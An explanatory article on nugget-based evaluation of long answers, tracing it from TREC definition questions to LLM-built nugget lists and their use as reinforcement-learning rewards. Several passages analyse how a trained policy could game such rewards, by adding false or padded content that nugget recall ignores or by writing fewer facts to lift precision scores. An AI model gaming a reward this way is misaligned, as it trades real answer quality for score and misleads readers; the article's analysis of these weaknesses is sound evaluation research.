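# Nugget-based evaluation of generated answers and its use as a training reward

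## What a nugget is and how nugget scores became rewards

Nugget-based evaluation is a method for grading written answers to open questions. An assessor lists the short facts, called nuggets, that a good answer should contain, then checks which of them a particular answer includes. The method dates from 2003, when people did both steps by hand to compare question-answering systems. Language models can now do both, and developers have begun to use the resulting scores to train other language models.

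One such list was made for a question in the 2024 round of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which research groups run their systems on the same questions. The question, one of 301 that year, was "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade" and came from the logs of the Bing search engine. Answers could be up to 400 words long. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 nuggets for this question, which a language model extracted from web pages. Five of them follow, with the verdicts that *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports for an answer by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

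| Nugget | Label | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | vital | yes |
| African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | vital | no |
| African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partly |
| African rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | vital | yes |
| African rulers' trade led to increased internal slavery | okay | partly |

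A nugget is a short fact that an answer can be checked for. Vital nuggets must appear in a good answer, while okay nuggets are useful but not essential. The full list has nine vital nuggets and six okay ones. Nugget creation is writing this list, and nugget assignment is deciding whether an answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all. Nugget recall is the share of the listed nuggets that the answer contains. The answer fully contains two of the four vital nuggets in the table, so its recall on those four is 0.5, not counting partial matches.

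Assignment is based on meaning, so an answer can contain a nugget without sharing a word with it. This leaves room for judgement even on plain facts. The GPT-4o answer lists "gold, guns, and other goods from Europe" among the rulers' gains and later says they traded captives for weapons. Many readers would give it full credit for the firearms nugget, but the language model that did the assignment gave it half credit.

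### From definition questions to language models

TREC's question-answering track began in 1999 with questions such as "How many calories are there in a Big Mac?", whose answers are either right or wrong. In 2003 the organisers added definition questions, such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?" An answer might cover the prince's wars but leave out his legacy, and a single mark of right or wrong wouldn't show that it was partly complete. So NIST broke the ideal answer into pieces and marked each piece.

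Ellen Voorhees describes the procedure, which NIST reused from the year before, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*. The assessor first read the answer strings from all the systems in one list. From these, and from searches made while preparing the question, the assessor wrote the nuggets and marked some as vital. The assessor then went through each system's response and ticked every nugget it matched in concept, whatever the wording. Recall counted only vital nuggets, but an answer was not penalized for including the others, called okay nuggets.

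Recall alone would have rewarded a system for returning everything it could find, so the score also had to penalize padding. NIST used a length penalty instead of precision (the share of an answer's content that is worth having) because assessors in a pilot study could not consistently count all the separate facts in a response. The scores were also noisy. With 50 questions, two systems had to differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real, and few of the 2003 systems were that far apart.

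The vital and okay labels were also a problem, because the order of the top systems depended on one person's view of what was essential. For the question "What is the Cassini space probe?" the assessor wrote 16 nuggets and marked half of them vital. The model of the launch rocket was vital, but the protests over launching plutonium into space were only okay. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005), in *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, disagreed with many of these labels and could find no workable rule behind them. To test the labels' effect, they kept the human assessors' matches from 2004 and reassigned the labels at random a thousand times. One of the year's two leading systems came first in 511 of the trials and the other in 463. On that evidence, nobody could say with confidence which system was best.

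Researchers in automatic summarisation measured a fact's importance differently. In the pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, several people summarise the same documents, and each fact's weight is the number of those summaries that contain it. If four people write summaries, a fact that all four include weighs 4, and a fact that only one includes weighs 1. A machine summary containing one fact of each sort earns 5 points. If the best possible pair of facts would have earned 8, its score is 5/8. This method takes more labour than asking one assessor to judge importance, but it depends less on that assessor's taste. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will pyramids built of nuggets topple over?*, applied the idea to TREC's nuggets, whose official score was based on the assumption that some facts matter more than others.

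People had to do all of this, and a research group with a new idea had to wait for the next large evaluation to find out whether it worked. In 2005, Lin and Demner-Fushman tried to automate the matching step with a program called POURPRE. It counts how many of a nugget's words occur together in one string of the answer. If a nugget has the words A, B, C and D, and the best string contains B, C and D, the match gets a score of 3/4. The program still needed a list of nuggets from a human assessor.

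This method was crude, but it ranked whole systems in much the same order as the assessors did. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.83 for a simple variant of POURPRE on the 2004 systems and 0.88 or slightly more on the 2003 systems. Of the 1,431 pairs of systems in 2003, the program put 81 in the wrong order, and the official scores in each of those pairs differed by at most 0.061, well inside the margin of error.

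The rankings of systems could be good even when individual matches were wrong. One sentence in the GPT-4o answer describes African rulers in a trade "where they exchanged captives for European goods", often weapons. It shares four of the six words in the firearms nugget but lacks "slaves" and "firearms", which carry most of the meaning. A sentence stating that African rulers never exchanged slaves for firearms would match all six. Such errors can cancel out over 50 questions and many systems, but they remain in the score of any single answer.

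Language models brought the method back because they can compare meanings. It was now used to evaluate retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. TREC opened a track for such systems in 2024, with a collection of 113 million passages of web text. As with the old definition questions, a good answer has to gather facts from several documents. Pradeep and colleagues revived the 2003 procedure for this task in a framework they named AutoNuggetizer, which uses language models both to create nuggets and to assign them. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) covers the track's second year, and *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) is a participant's paper from its third.

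A list of nuggets can grade documents as well as answers. In *FreshStack*, Thakur, Lin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to derive nuggets from programmers' questions and accepted answers on Stack Overflow, and then to judge which retrieved documents supported each nugget. The questions run to hundreds of words and mix prose with code, so a document may help with one part and be useless for the rest. Judging a document against one short fact at a time is easier than judging whether it is relevant overall.

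### Containing the right facts and getting facts right

Nugget recall is easy to confuse with the measure in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which also uses short facts. They split an answer into atomic facts, each conveying one piece of information, and computed the percentage that a trusted source supports. Human checkers compared generated biographies with Wikipedia and found support for 58% of the facts in those by the ChatGPT of the time, and for 71.5% in those by PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

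Claim precision uses a list of facts taken from the answer, while nugget recall uses a list taken from the sources or written by an assessor who has read them. Precision therefore drops when the answer contains something unsupported, and recall drops when the answer leaves out something it should contain.

Precision and recall can differ widely, as two invented answers to the triangle-trade question show. The first is a single sentence, "African rulers captured people and sold them to Europeans as slaves." Everything in it is supported, so its precision is 1, but it covers only one of the four vital nuggets in the table, so its recall is 0.25. The second answer contains all four nuggets, which gives it a recall of 1, but it adds four falsehoods, such as the claim that the rulers owned the slave ships. If each nugget and each falsehood counts as one claim, its precision is 0.5. A reader unfamiliar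 with the subject might well prefer the second answer, even though it would leave them believing four falsehoods.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its FActScore by writing fewer facts, or by declining to answer when it is unsure, since the score excludes questions the model does not attempt. They give the example of a short, high-precision biography of Mary I of England that recounts how she lost her place in the line of succession but leaves out how she regained it and became queen.

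Pradeep and colleagues write that their nugget scores do not measure invented content. TREC handles that separately, by checking whether the passages that an answer cites support its sentences. An answer is grounded if its statements have support in the given sources or in reliable knowledge, and a high nugget score is not evidence of grounding. This does little harm in a comparison of systems as long as someone also reports a grounding score. It matters more when a model is trained only to increase nugget recall.

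### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and receives a number, the reward, for each one. Training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. A second language model that computes the reward by checking the answer against a list is called the judge, or in some papers a verifier. The list need not consist of facts. It can be a rubric, which is any question-specific list of weighted criteria and may include faults to avoid. A nugget list is a rubric whose criteria are all presence-based, meaning that an answer meets each one by including something.

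People who train models want such a list because they need a reward they can check for long answers. For short answers they already had exact match, which is easy to compute and check. It compares the policy's answer with a reference string, so if the reference is "Prague" and the policy writes "the city of Prague", a strict comparison gives no reward. Exact match does not work for answers of several paragraphs, because two good answers will almost never share their wording. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, make this case for models that use a search engine. They also criticize the usual substitute, in which a language model ranks whole answers by preference. A ranking can handle rewording, but nobody can check it. A single overall grade is also hard to check, because a mark of 7 out of 10 does not show which three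 points the judge deducted or whether the deductions were justified.

A nugget list replaces a single grade with small verdicts that a person could look up and dispute. Ma and colleagues treat a short answer as a list with one nugget and a long answer as a list with many, so the same kind of reward works for both. The judge checks each nugget, and the reward is nugget recall, the weighted share of nuggets that the answer contains. Some developers aim for nugget recall without reinforcement learning. *NuggetIndex* (2026) describes a search system that stores and retrieves small nugget-like facts. The paper considers it a benefit that these facts resemble what evaluators score, because developers can then tune retrieval directly for nugget recall.

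Ma and colleagues go further and describe nugget rewards as resistant to reward hacking, which means raising a reward while moving away from the quality it was meant to measure. They reason that a search-using model exists to find and report the facts that answer a question, and nuggets are those facts, so the model can raise its reward only by doing what it is meant to do. This is plausible for omissions, but it does not account for false or unnecessary material added to an answer. The invented answer with four falsehoods would earn the full reward on the four vital nuggets, and so would an answer ten times as long that contained the same facts.

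How a policy learns from such a score depends on the training algorithm. A common one is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional model, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO dispenses with that model and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it in plain terms, compares multiple answers to a single question. The policy writes a group of answers; in the DeepSeekMath experiments there were 64 per question. Each answer gets a reward *r*, and the algorithm converts it into an advantage:

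advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the triangle-trade question and their recall scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the wording of the last answer more likely and that of the first less likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a false sentence in the best-scoring answer as much as the sentences that raised its score. Another term in the objective penalises the policy for drifting too far from a reference model, normally an earlier version of itself.

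Here a reward matters only relative to the others in its group. If all four answers contain the same nuggets, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question, however good or bad the answers are. The judge therefore needs to put different answers to the same question in the right order. Question-level agreement is how closely two methods match on that task. System-level agreement is how closely they match when ranking whole systems by their average scores over many questions, which POURPRE achieved using only word counts. In 2025, Pradeep and colleagues found strong system-level agreement with human assessors but wrote that agreement on individual questions needed more work. Training depends on the order of answers within each question, so the system-level result is evidence about a different task. The judge's random mistakes will partly cancel over thousands of training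 questions, but a consistent preference, such as one for longer answers, would push the policy the same way each time.

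## Writing the list of facts from the sources

A nugget score is less reliable if the list of facts omits useful ones or includes trivial or false ones, because an answer gets credit for every listed fact it contains and for no others. In TREC's early rounds, one assessor read the material and chose all the facts for the list. AutoNuggetizer breaks this work into steps so that a language model can do some or all of them.

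### The AutoNuggetizer procedure

The facts come from a pool of passages that search systems have retrieved for the question. NIST assessors first grade these passages for relevance, or a program called UMBRELA does so by prompting GPT-4o. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and Thakur, 2024) reproduced a method that researchers at Microsoft Bing had described without releasing any software.

*Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) describes the grades on a scale from 0 to 3. A passage graded 0 has nothing to do with the question, and a passage graded 1 seems related but does not answer it. A grade of 2 means the passage has some answer, which may be unclear or buried in other material, and a grade of 3 means it contains the exact answer. AutoNuggetizer reads every passage graded 1 or higher, so the list can include facts from passages that don't answer the question.

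UMBRELA also accepts more passages than human assessors do. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), from the same group, covers 27 questions for which the assessors and UMBRELA graded the same pools. Out of roughly 330 passages per question, the assessors gave 157 a grade of at least 1, and UMBRELA gave 225 such a grade. Most of the difference was in passages at grade 1.

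GPT-4o then builds the list over several turns, starting from an empty one. At each turn it receives the question, the current list and some new text, and returns an updated list. Each nugget should have 1 to 12 words. The list can hold at most 30 nuggets, without redundancy and in decreasing order of importance. The prompt also calls for the more "interesting" information, without defining the term. If GPT-4o drops a fact to make room for another, the dropped fact will probably return only if a later passage repeats it, so the order in which GPT-4o reads the passages may affect the final list.

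GPT-4o labels the nuggets as vital or okay, at most ten at a time, using a separate prompt that contains the question and the nuggets but none of the passages. Finally, the program sorts the nuggets by importance and keeps the first 20. This usually removes a few okay nuggets, and also some vital ones when more than 20 are vital.

### How much of the work people do

For the 2024 track, Pradeep and colleagues compared lists with three degrees of human involvement.

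| List | Who grades the passages | Who writes the list | Assessor's time on the list | Average number of nuggets | Share labelled vital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | UMBRELA | GPT-4o | none | 18.7 | 72.5% |
| Edited | assessor | GPT-4o, then assessor | about 1 hour | 14.1 | 61.1% |
| Handwritten | assessor | assessor | about 2.5 hours | 13.7 | 59.0% |

These averages cover 301, 36 and 20 questions respectively, but the gap between model and assessor remains when the questions are the same. On the 20 questions with handwritten lists, the automatic lists had about 13 vital nuggets each and the assessors' lists about 8. An answer that contained only the assessor's eight vital facts would miss at least five of the model's. The nuggets were of similar length, around seven or eight tokens, so the model did not get its longer lists by cutting facts into smaller pieces.

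For the edited lists, GPT-4o drafted 30 nuggets without importance labels, deliberately too many. Assessors then deleted, added and combined nuggets, with the relevant passages available to them. Pradeep and colleagues consider the resulting lists quite similar in meaning to the automatic ones, but small differences in wording can change a score. For the triangle-trade question, the automatic list has the nugget "African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans", while the edited list mentions only the sale. The automatic nugget is compound, meaning that it makes two claims, so an answer that mentions only the sale may get partial credit or none.

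The assessor also wrote three okay nuggets about who was sold: war captives, criminals and debtors. The GPT-4o answer mentioned none of these groups, which counted as three misses. If the assessor had put all three groups in one nugget, it would have counted as one. How finely a nugget writer divides a subject therefore affects its weight in the score, even before anyone labels the nuggets.

Editing a model's draft takes less than half the time of writing the list by hand, but it may give the draft too much influence. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warns of rubber-stamping, where people who see a machine's proposal before forming their own view tend to accept it even when it is wrong. Pradeep and colleagues take the hour spent on each question as a sign that their assessors deliberated. It does suggest care, but an assessor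 can spend that time improving the draft without considering what it leaves out. Pradeep and colleagues also mention anchoring on the draft as a possible reason automatic scores agreed better with edited lists than with handwritten ones.

Dietz's annotation tool reverses the order. An expert reads answers from several systems, anonymised and in random order, and highlights text or types notes about what matters. The expert also decides whether an answer must include each fact, should include it or should avoid it. A language model then rewrites the expert's notes as a nugget in a standard wording, and the tool shows which answers would match it. If none do, the nugget may be too narrow, and if they all do, it cannot separate good answers from poor ones.

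Even this division of labour can produce a compound nugget. In Dietz's example, an expert highlights a sentence about the avocado industry in Mexico and notes "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity". The model proposes a question about "increased criminal activity and law-enforcement challenges". The law-enforcement challenges come from the highlighted sentence, not the note, so the expert would have to notice the addition and decide whether it belongs. Dietz describes a prototype and does not report testing whether it helps experts write better lists.

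Few nugget lists are still written by people alone. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) says the report-writing pilot in TREC's 2024 NeuCLIR track is the only public RAG benchmark with a nugget list made entirely without language models.

### Nuggets as questions with answers

The NeuCLIR assessors wrote their nuggets as questions, rather than as statements like AutoNuggetizer's. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed this form in the ARGUE framework, where a nugget is a question with one or more acceptable answers. The assessor writes the questions, takes the answers from the document collection and records which documents support each answer.

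*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the advantage of questions with the height of the Statue of Liberty, which one source may give as 305 feet and another as 93 metres. Written as statements, these could become two nuggets and the height would count twice, whereas a question about the height makes one nugget with two acceptable answers. Questions also suit multilingual collections, since answers from Russian and Chinese documents can be grouped under the same English question.

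The list's author can also specify how many of a question's answers a response must include. For example, the question "Whom did African rulers sell?" could have war captives, criminals and debtors as its answers. A response needs to name only one of these groups if the author joins them with OR, but all three if the author uses AND.

Li and colleagues generate this kind of list automatically. A language model summarises each document and writes one to six question-and-answer pairs from the summary. To find duplicates, the program first compares the questions' embeddings, numerical representations that lie close together when texts are similar. A language model then checks whether the close pairs mean the same thing, and the program merges those that do, keeping all their answers. With another prompt, a language model removes answers that look implausible or contradict the rest. A classifier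 then picks the 20 best questions using 19 criteria, including clarity, relevance and fit with the requester's goals.

They also tried picking the questions that came up in the most documents, by analogy with the pyramid method. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the writer, lists chosen this way reproduced the system ranking from human lists less well than a random selection from the same candidates. The analogy may be weaker than it looks, because a pyramid weight reflects what people chose to keep in a short summary. A count of documents reflects only how often writers repeated something, which may be background the requester already knows.

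### Extracting facts and choosing them

FreshStack avoids much of the problem of choosing which facts to include by starting from an accepted answer on Stack Overflow. A programmer has already decided what the questioner needs, so GPT-4o only has to divide the answer into nuggets, usually three or four. Thakur and colleagues had a machine-learning researcher check the lists for 60 questions. The researcher found that 96.4% of the nuggets contained only information from the answer, and that the lists covered 96.6% of the key points. The researcher judged about 10% of the nuggets minor or repetitive, and almost half of those were the last on their list.

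An accepted answer may contain facts that the document collection lacks. Thakur and colleagues therefore discarded every question with a nugget that no retrieved document supported, about a third of the total.

A comparison on medical questions separates extraction from selection more clearly. In *Can Large Language Models Accurately Generate Answer Keys for Health-related Questions?*, Bartles, Gupta and Demner-Fushman (2025) took 40 reference answers from a TREC track and wrote 498 nuggets from them by hand, with at least two people reviewing each. They then asked 17 language models to produce nuggets from different inputs. A program paired each model nugget with at most one human nugget if their embeddings were similar enough, then computed F1, which combines precision and recall.

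Models given the question, the reference answer and an example reached a best F1 of 76%. The best score was about 35% with only the question and 34% with the question and documents, even though one version of the test supplied the documents that the reference answer cited. Giving models documents as well as the reference answer lowered the best score to 63%.

Human raters checked three of the questions and found a similar pattern. The lists that three leading models wrote from the answer covered 55% to 67% of the human nuggets, but the lists they wrote from the cited documents covered 5% to 22%.

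These figures probably overstate how bad the document-based lists were. Bartles and colleagues had one reference answer per question, so a correct and useful fact from elsewhere counted as a mistake. If the reference answer recommended surgery without naming a procedure, a model that named one got no credit. They argue that this shouldn't affect the ranking of models, since all of them were scored against the same reference. But it does affect the comparison between inputs, because a model given the reference answer is much less likely to list facts that aren't in it. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are also well behind those of late 2026. The experiment does show that choosing the same facts an expert would choose from a stack of documents, as AutoNuggetizer has to, is much harder than extracting facts from a finished answer.

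Li and colleagues examined one such difference in choice. For a request about the Murchison meteorite, they paired ten questions by human assessors with the closest ones from their automatic list. Only two pairs were clearly equivalent, including the one about where the meteorite fell. The pair with the highest embedding similarity, above both of these, combined the assessors' question about what the meteorite's sugars indicate about the origin of life on Earth with an automatic question about the method scientists had used to find the sugars. Bartles and colleagues used a different embedding model, and their automatic scores agreed with the human checks on the three questions, but the example is a reason to give little weight to small differences in such scores.

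### What the pool leaves out

Assessors cannot read 113 million passages for each question. Evaluation organisers therefore use pooling, which means they combine the top results from several systems and have assessors judge only those. If every system ranks a relevant passage too low, no one judges it, and any fact that appears only there stays off the list. This problem is called pool bias, and it means that an answer can get no credit for a correct, useful fact. Systems that search in a new way are the most likely to lose credit, because they find facts that the pooled systems missed. During training, the policy gets no reward for finding such facts unless the developers also update the list.

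Mayfield and colleagues recommend adding to the pool by interactive search, in which a person looks for relevant documents using any helpful tool. Another option is active learning, where a classifier suggests documents and learns from each of the assessor's judgements.

Ma and colleagues try to remove the bias by letting a model keep searching. Their list-building method is part of Search-Gen-V, the project behind the nugget rewards described earlier. It grows a tree of alternating queries and passages, with the original question as the root. A language model reads each retrieved passage and writes new queries by replacing a term with a synonym or with a broader or narrower one, or by changing a condition such as time or place. Each new query retrieves more passages.

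For the triangle-trade question, a passage that mentions the kingdom of Dahomey might lead to a query about Dahomey's part in the trade, which might find passages that the original wording would have missed. A branch stops growing when a query finds no new passages, or when all the queries written from a passage resemble earlier ones. The model then extracts nuggets of about 10 to 20 words from every passage in the tree, discards those with no solid connection to the question, merges similar ones and labels the rest as vital or okay.

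This takes one to two hours per question, so the 3,000 questions that Ma and colleagues drew from one dataset represent 3,000 to 6,000 hours of processing, though a developer can run many questions at once. The search should find more than a fixed pool does, but running out of new results doesn't show that it has found everything, because the retriever may be unable to reach some passages from any of the queries. The stopping rule also depends on the model's judgement of which queries are similar, and the prompt for that judgement has one instruction to treat "older people" and "elderly individuals" as different, followed by another to treat them as similar.

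Another way to fill gaps is to merge lists from two model families, on the assumption that the models overlook different things. Li and colleagues give some reason to expect this: questions from Llama 3.3 were well formed and faithful to the documents, but tended to fit the requester less closely than questions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A merged list still can't contain a fact from a passage that neither model saw, and it will contain more duplicates, which have to be combined. In *RAVine* (2025), the model that merges nuggets is prompted to record which original nuggets went into each new one, so a person can check whether merging lost a detail or created a compound nugget.

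A longer list is not always more useful, and every extra nugget adds to the work of checking answers. In *Too Many Questions*, Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026) aim for short lists that separate strong systems. A language model compares two systems' answers, picks the better one and writes a question that the winner answers much better than the loser. Each pair can add at most one new question, and the process stops at 20 questions or after 100 pairs.

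This method suits ranking systems against each other, but the list doesn't cover everything a reader needs. It tends to omit facts that every system includes, even important ones, and it omits facts that no system found.

Dietz and colleagues also tested lists that a model wrote from the query alone. On two of the three TREC 2025 tracks they examined, these lists reproduced the official rankings surprisingly well, often with only five questions. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the test questions may be too easy to require a search, or that the organisers had used language models to develop them. On such questions, reproducing the official ranking is weak evidence that a list captured what was in the sources.

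### Outdated, false and disputed facts

Finding more passages can make other faults worse, because a large collection contains both old and new pages. Suppose a software library renamed a function last year. With a list built from the earlier documentation, an answer that gives the current name scores lower than one that gives the old name. If the list contains both names as separate nuggets, an answer must also include the obsolete one to get full marks.

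Ma and colleagues check whether each passage fits the time period the query calls for. When a query asks for floods in 2015, only information from that year passes. A query about the effects of the 2008 financial crisis can also use later material. The check also covers questions about things newer than the collection. A search for the iPhone 17 Pro's camera in a collection from before its release will return passages on earlier phones, which look relevant but are wrong.

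An error in a source can end up in the list of facts. Mayfield and colleagues assume that the documents are truthful and leave verification to others, as is common when evaluating search systems. An answer then gets credit for repeating the error but not for correcting it. Checking citations won't reveal the error, because the source does support the false statement. Noticing it requires knowledge of the subject or a second source.

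Disputed questions may have no correct list of facts. Mayfield and colleagues describe nuggets as "opinions instead of facts", because the assessor decides what a report has to include. One vital nugget for the triangle-trade question is that African rulers' involvement was crucial to the trade's scale. This is a historical judgement, and an answer that attributes the scale mainly to European demand would lose credit for disagreeing with it.

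The question-and-answer form can hold both views, but a one-sided answer still earns full credit if they are joined with OR. Joining them with AND requires the answer to present both. The automatic clean-up in DoGMaTiQ deletes answers that contradict the others, so it may also unintentionally remove a minority view.

Which facts are vital also depends on who is asking. Bartles and colleagues used medical questions, including one about what a mutation in the gene RUNX2 will affect in the future. The reference answer mentions bone deformities, short stature and extra teeth. A dentist might consider the teeth vital and the height background, while a parent might mainly want to know how serious the condition is. AutoNuggetizer's labelling prompt doesn't describe the reader, so GPT-4o has to label the nuggets without that information. Li and colleagues score each nugget for how well it fits the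 requester's role, background and goals, but the request has to describe these, and a typical search query is only a few words long.

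## Matching an answer to the list and computing the score

A person or a model checks each answer against the finished list of nuggets, and the verdicts are then combined into a score. For TREC's 2024 RAG track, NIST's assessors graded 45 submissions on 56 questions, which took about 35,000 separate verdicts. GPT-4o graded all 146 submissions on all 301 questions, which took over 800,000.

### How a judge labels nuggets

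To assign nuggets, AutoNuggetizer sends GPT-4o the question, the whole answer and at most ten nuggets per call, so a list of 20 takes two calls. GPT-4o labels each nugget "support" (a full match), "partial support" or "no support". The word "support" is a little misleading, because GPT-4o checks only whether the answer states the nugget, not whether the nugget is true or the answer cites a source.

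The prompt does not specify how much of a nugget an answer must cover to earn the partial label. The label suits an answer that makes only one of a nugget's two claims. It is harder to apply when the nugget is that the rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale, and the answer calls their role "significant" without mentioning scale. The prompt also includes an instruction for GPT-4o not to explain its labels, so a person who disputes a label can check it against the answer but cannot see the reason for it.

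The assessors used the same three labels without seeing the labels GPT-4o had assigned. Each assessor worked from a list they had written or edited, so they knew what they had meant by each nugget, while GPT-4o had only the wording.

Some judges assess an answer in smaller pieces. Auto-ARGUE, which uses a language model to automate the ARGUE framework, goes through a report one sentence at a time. *Insider Knowledge* describes how it checks whether each sentence correctly answers one of the nugget questions. This shows which sentences earned credit, but sentences often depend on the ones around them. The GPT-4o answer on the triangle trade ends with a sentence that begins "Their involvement was crucial", and a judge given only that sentence could not tell whose involvement it meant.

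### Where people and GPT-4o disagreed

Pradeep and colleagues had both the assessors and GPT-4o label the same answers against the same lists, so the comparison tests assignment separately from list writing. The percentages below are shares of all answer–nugget pairs.

| List | Who assigned the labels | Support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | assessors | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
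| Edited | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |
| Handwritten | assessors | 33.6% | 3.5% | 62.9% |
| Handwritten | GPT-4o | 24.6% | 17.6% | 57.8% |

On the edited lists, GPT-4o used the partial label almost three times as often as the assessors did. They agreed on full support for 23.8% of the pairs and on no support for 47.6%, so they agreed on at least 71% overall. GPT-4o gave less than full support to a third of the pairs that the assessors had labeled as full support, and at least partial support to about 18% of the pairs that they had labeled as no support.

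Pradeep and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was slightly stricter than the assessors overall. The effect on the score depends on how much credit a partial label earns. If it earns none, the average credit per nugget on the edited lists is 35.6% with the assessors' labels and 27.2% with GPT-4o's, a gap of 8.4 points. If it earns half, the averages are 38.9% and 36.6%, a gap of 2.3 points. The gaps on the handwritten lists are similar, at 9 and 2 points. GPT-4o seems to have found roughly as much of the content as the assessors did but to have labeled fewer matches as complete.

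A different prompt or a newer model might change this. Pradeep and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with only one assessor per question, so they could not determine how much of the disagreement would also occur between two people.

The 2004 question-answering track accidentally provided some evidence of how consistent a single assessor is. Several groups submitted two runs with identical answers to the open-ended questions, and the assessors graded both without adjusting the scores to match. Voorhees reports 13 such pairs, each covering 64 questions. In nine of the pairs, at least one question got two different scores for the same text, and in the worst case 12 questions did. Across all pairs, the scores differed in about 6% of comparisons, which never changed a run's average by more than 0.012. The assessors had only two labels, present or absent, so this rate isn't directly comparable with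 GPT-4o's. It does suggest that assessors' carelessness or indecision explains only some of the disagreement in 2024.

### A small judge that copies a larger one

A judge for reinforcement learning has to be accurate and use little compute. If the policy writes 64 answers to a question and the list has 20 nuggets, the judge must give 1,280 verdicts each time that question comes up in training. Ma and colleagues therefore trained Search-Gen-V-4B, a judge with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

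They used distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled answers written by six other models. The small model first learned to imitate both the labels and the short reasoning that came with them. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, where 70% of the reward depended on agreement with Gemini's labels and the rest on correct formatting.

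Search-Gen-V can handle answers of any length because a program first splits them into blocks of about a paragraph. The judge checks every nugget against every block, and the program keeps each nugget's best label. If the firearms nugget gets "no support" in the first paragraph, "partial support" in the second and "support" in the third, its final label is "support".

This rule has some drawbacks that Ma and colleagues do not measure. Suppose one paragraph says that African rulers exchanged captives for European goods, and the next says that these goods were mostly firearms. Each paragraph might earn only a partial label, so the answer's best label would be partial even though the answer as a whole contains the nugget. A later paragraph that retracts an earlier claim has no effect, because the better label stands. Longer answers also have more chances to benefit from a judging error. If the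 judge wrongly credited an absent nugget in 2% of blocks, and its errors were independent, a one-block answer would have a 2% chance of getting undeserved credit for that nugget, and a ten-block answer would have an 18% chance.

Splitting the answer into paragraphs also makes most labels negative, because most paragraphs lack most of the nuggets. In the original training data, 84.7% of the teacher's labels were "no support", so a judge that always gave that label would have been right most of the time but useless. Ma and colleagues resampled the data until that share was about half. They also scored judges by F1 averaged equally over the three labels, so that a judge could not do well by ignoring the rare ones.

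They tested the judge on 84 questions from the 2024 TREC track. The trained judge had an average F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a 4-billion-parameter model without the training and 0.74 for Qwen3-235B, a model almost 60 times as large. Nearly all the improvement came from the imitation stage, which alone raised F1 to 0.70. All three models did worse on longer reports from a benchmark for research agents, where the trained judge scored 0.57, the untrained model 0.42 and Qwen3-235B 0.61.

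These figures measure agreement with another model, because the reference labels also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge would therefore score higher for copying Gemini's mistakes than for correcting them. To choose between Gemini and Qwen3-235B as the teacher, Ma and colleagues asked human experts to judge the labels on which the two disagreed. Qwen labelled each nugget several times and took the most common result. The experts preferred Gemini's label in 281 cases and Qwen's in 225 (42%), with 31 ties. The F1 test would count those 225 Qwen labels as errors, so the score of 0.74 for Qwen3-235B may understate how good it is. The test still shows that a small model can take over most of a larger model's labelling at far lower cost.

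Ma and colleagues also compared the trained judge's scores with comprehensiveness grades for 119 research reports and found a correlation of 0.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave those grades, so this is also agreement between models, here from the same family.

For short answers, the judge works best as a check on answers that exact match has rejected. On questions answered by a single name or a yes or no, exact match agreed with the reference labels better than the trained judge did, with an F1 of 0.82 against 0.77. When Ma and colleagues used exact match first and passed only the rejected answers to the judge, F1 rose to 0.94. Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, and the judge can accept correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, such as "the city of Prague" for "Prague".

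### The same answers with two judges

The choice of judge can change a score more than most improvements to a system would. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used lists of required and optional points, which correspond to vital and okay nuggets. Two judges, Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, marked each point as covered or missing in the same set of answers. For biographies written by the small model Qwen3-4B, the coverage score was 0.824 with Gemini as the judge and 0.360 with GPT-OSS.

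This was the widest gap they reported for that model. On a set of questions about supplied documents, the two scores were 0.645 and 0.560. On the biographies, the gap between the judges' scores was wide enough to reverse a comparison between the model and a version that Wang and colleagues had trained to avoid unsupported statements. The trained version's biographies scored 0.684 with Gemini and 0.527 with GPT-OSS. The training seemed to have made the answers less complete when scored by one judge and more complete when scored by the other. Their main results average the two judges' scores, which gives 0.592 for the original model's biographies, far from the score either judge gave.

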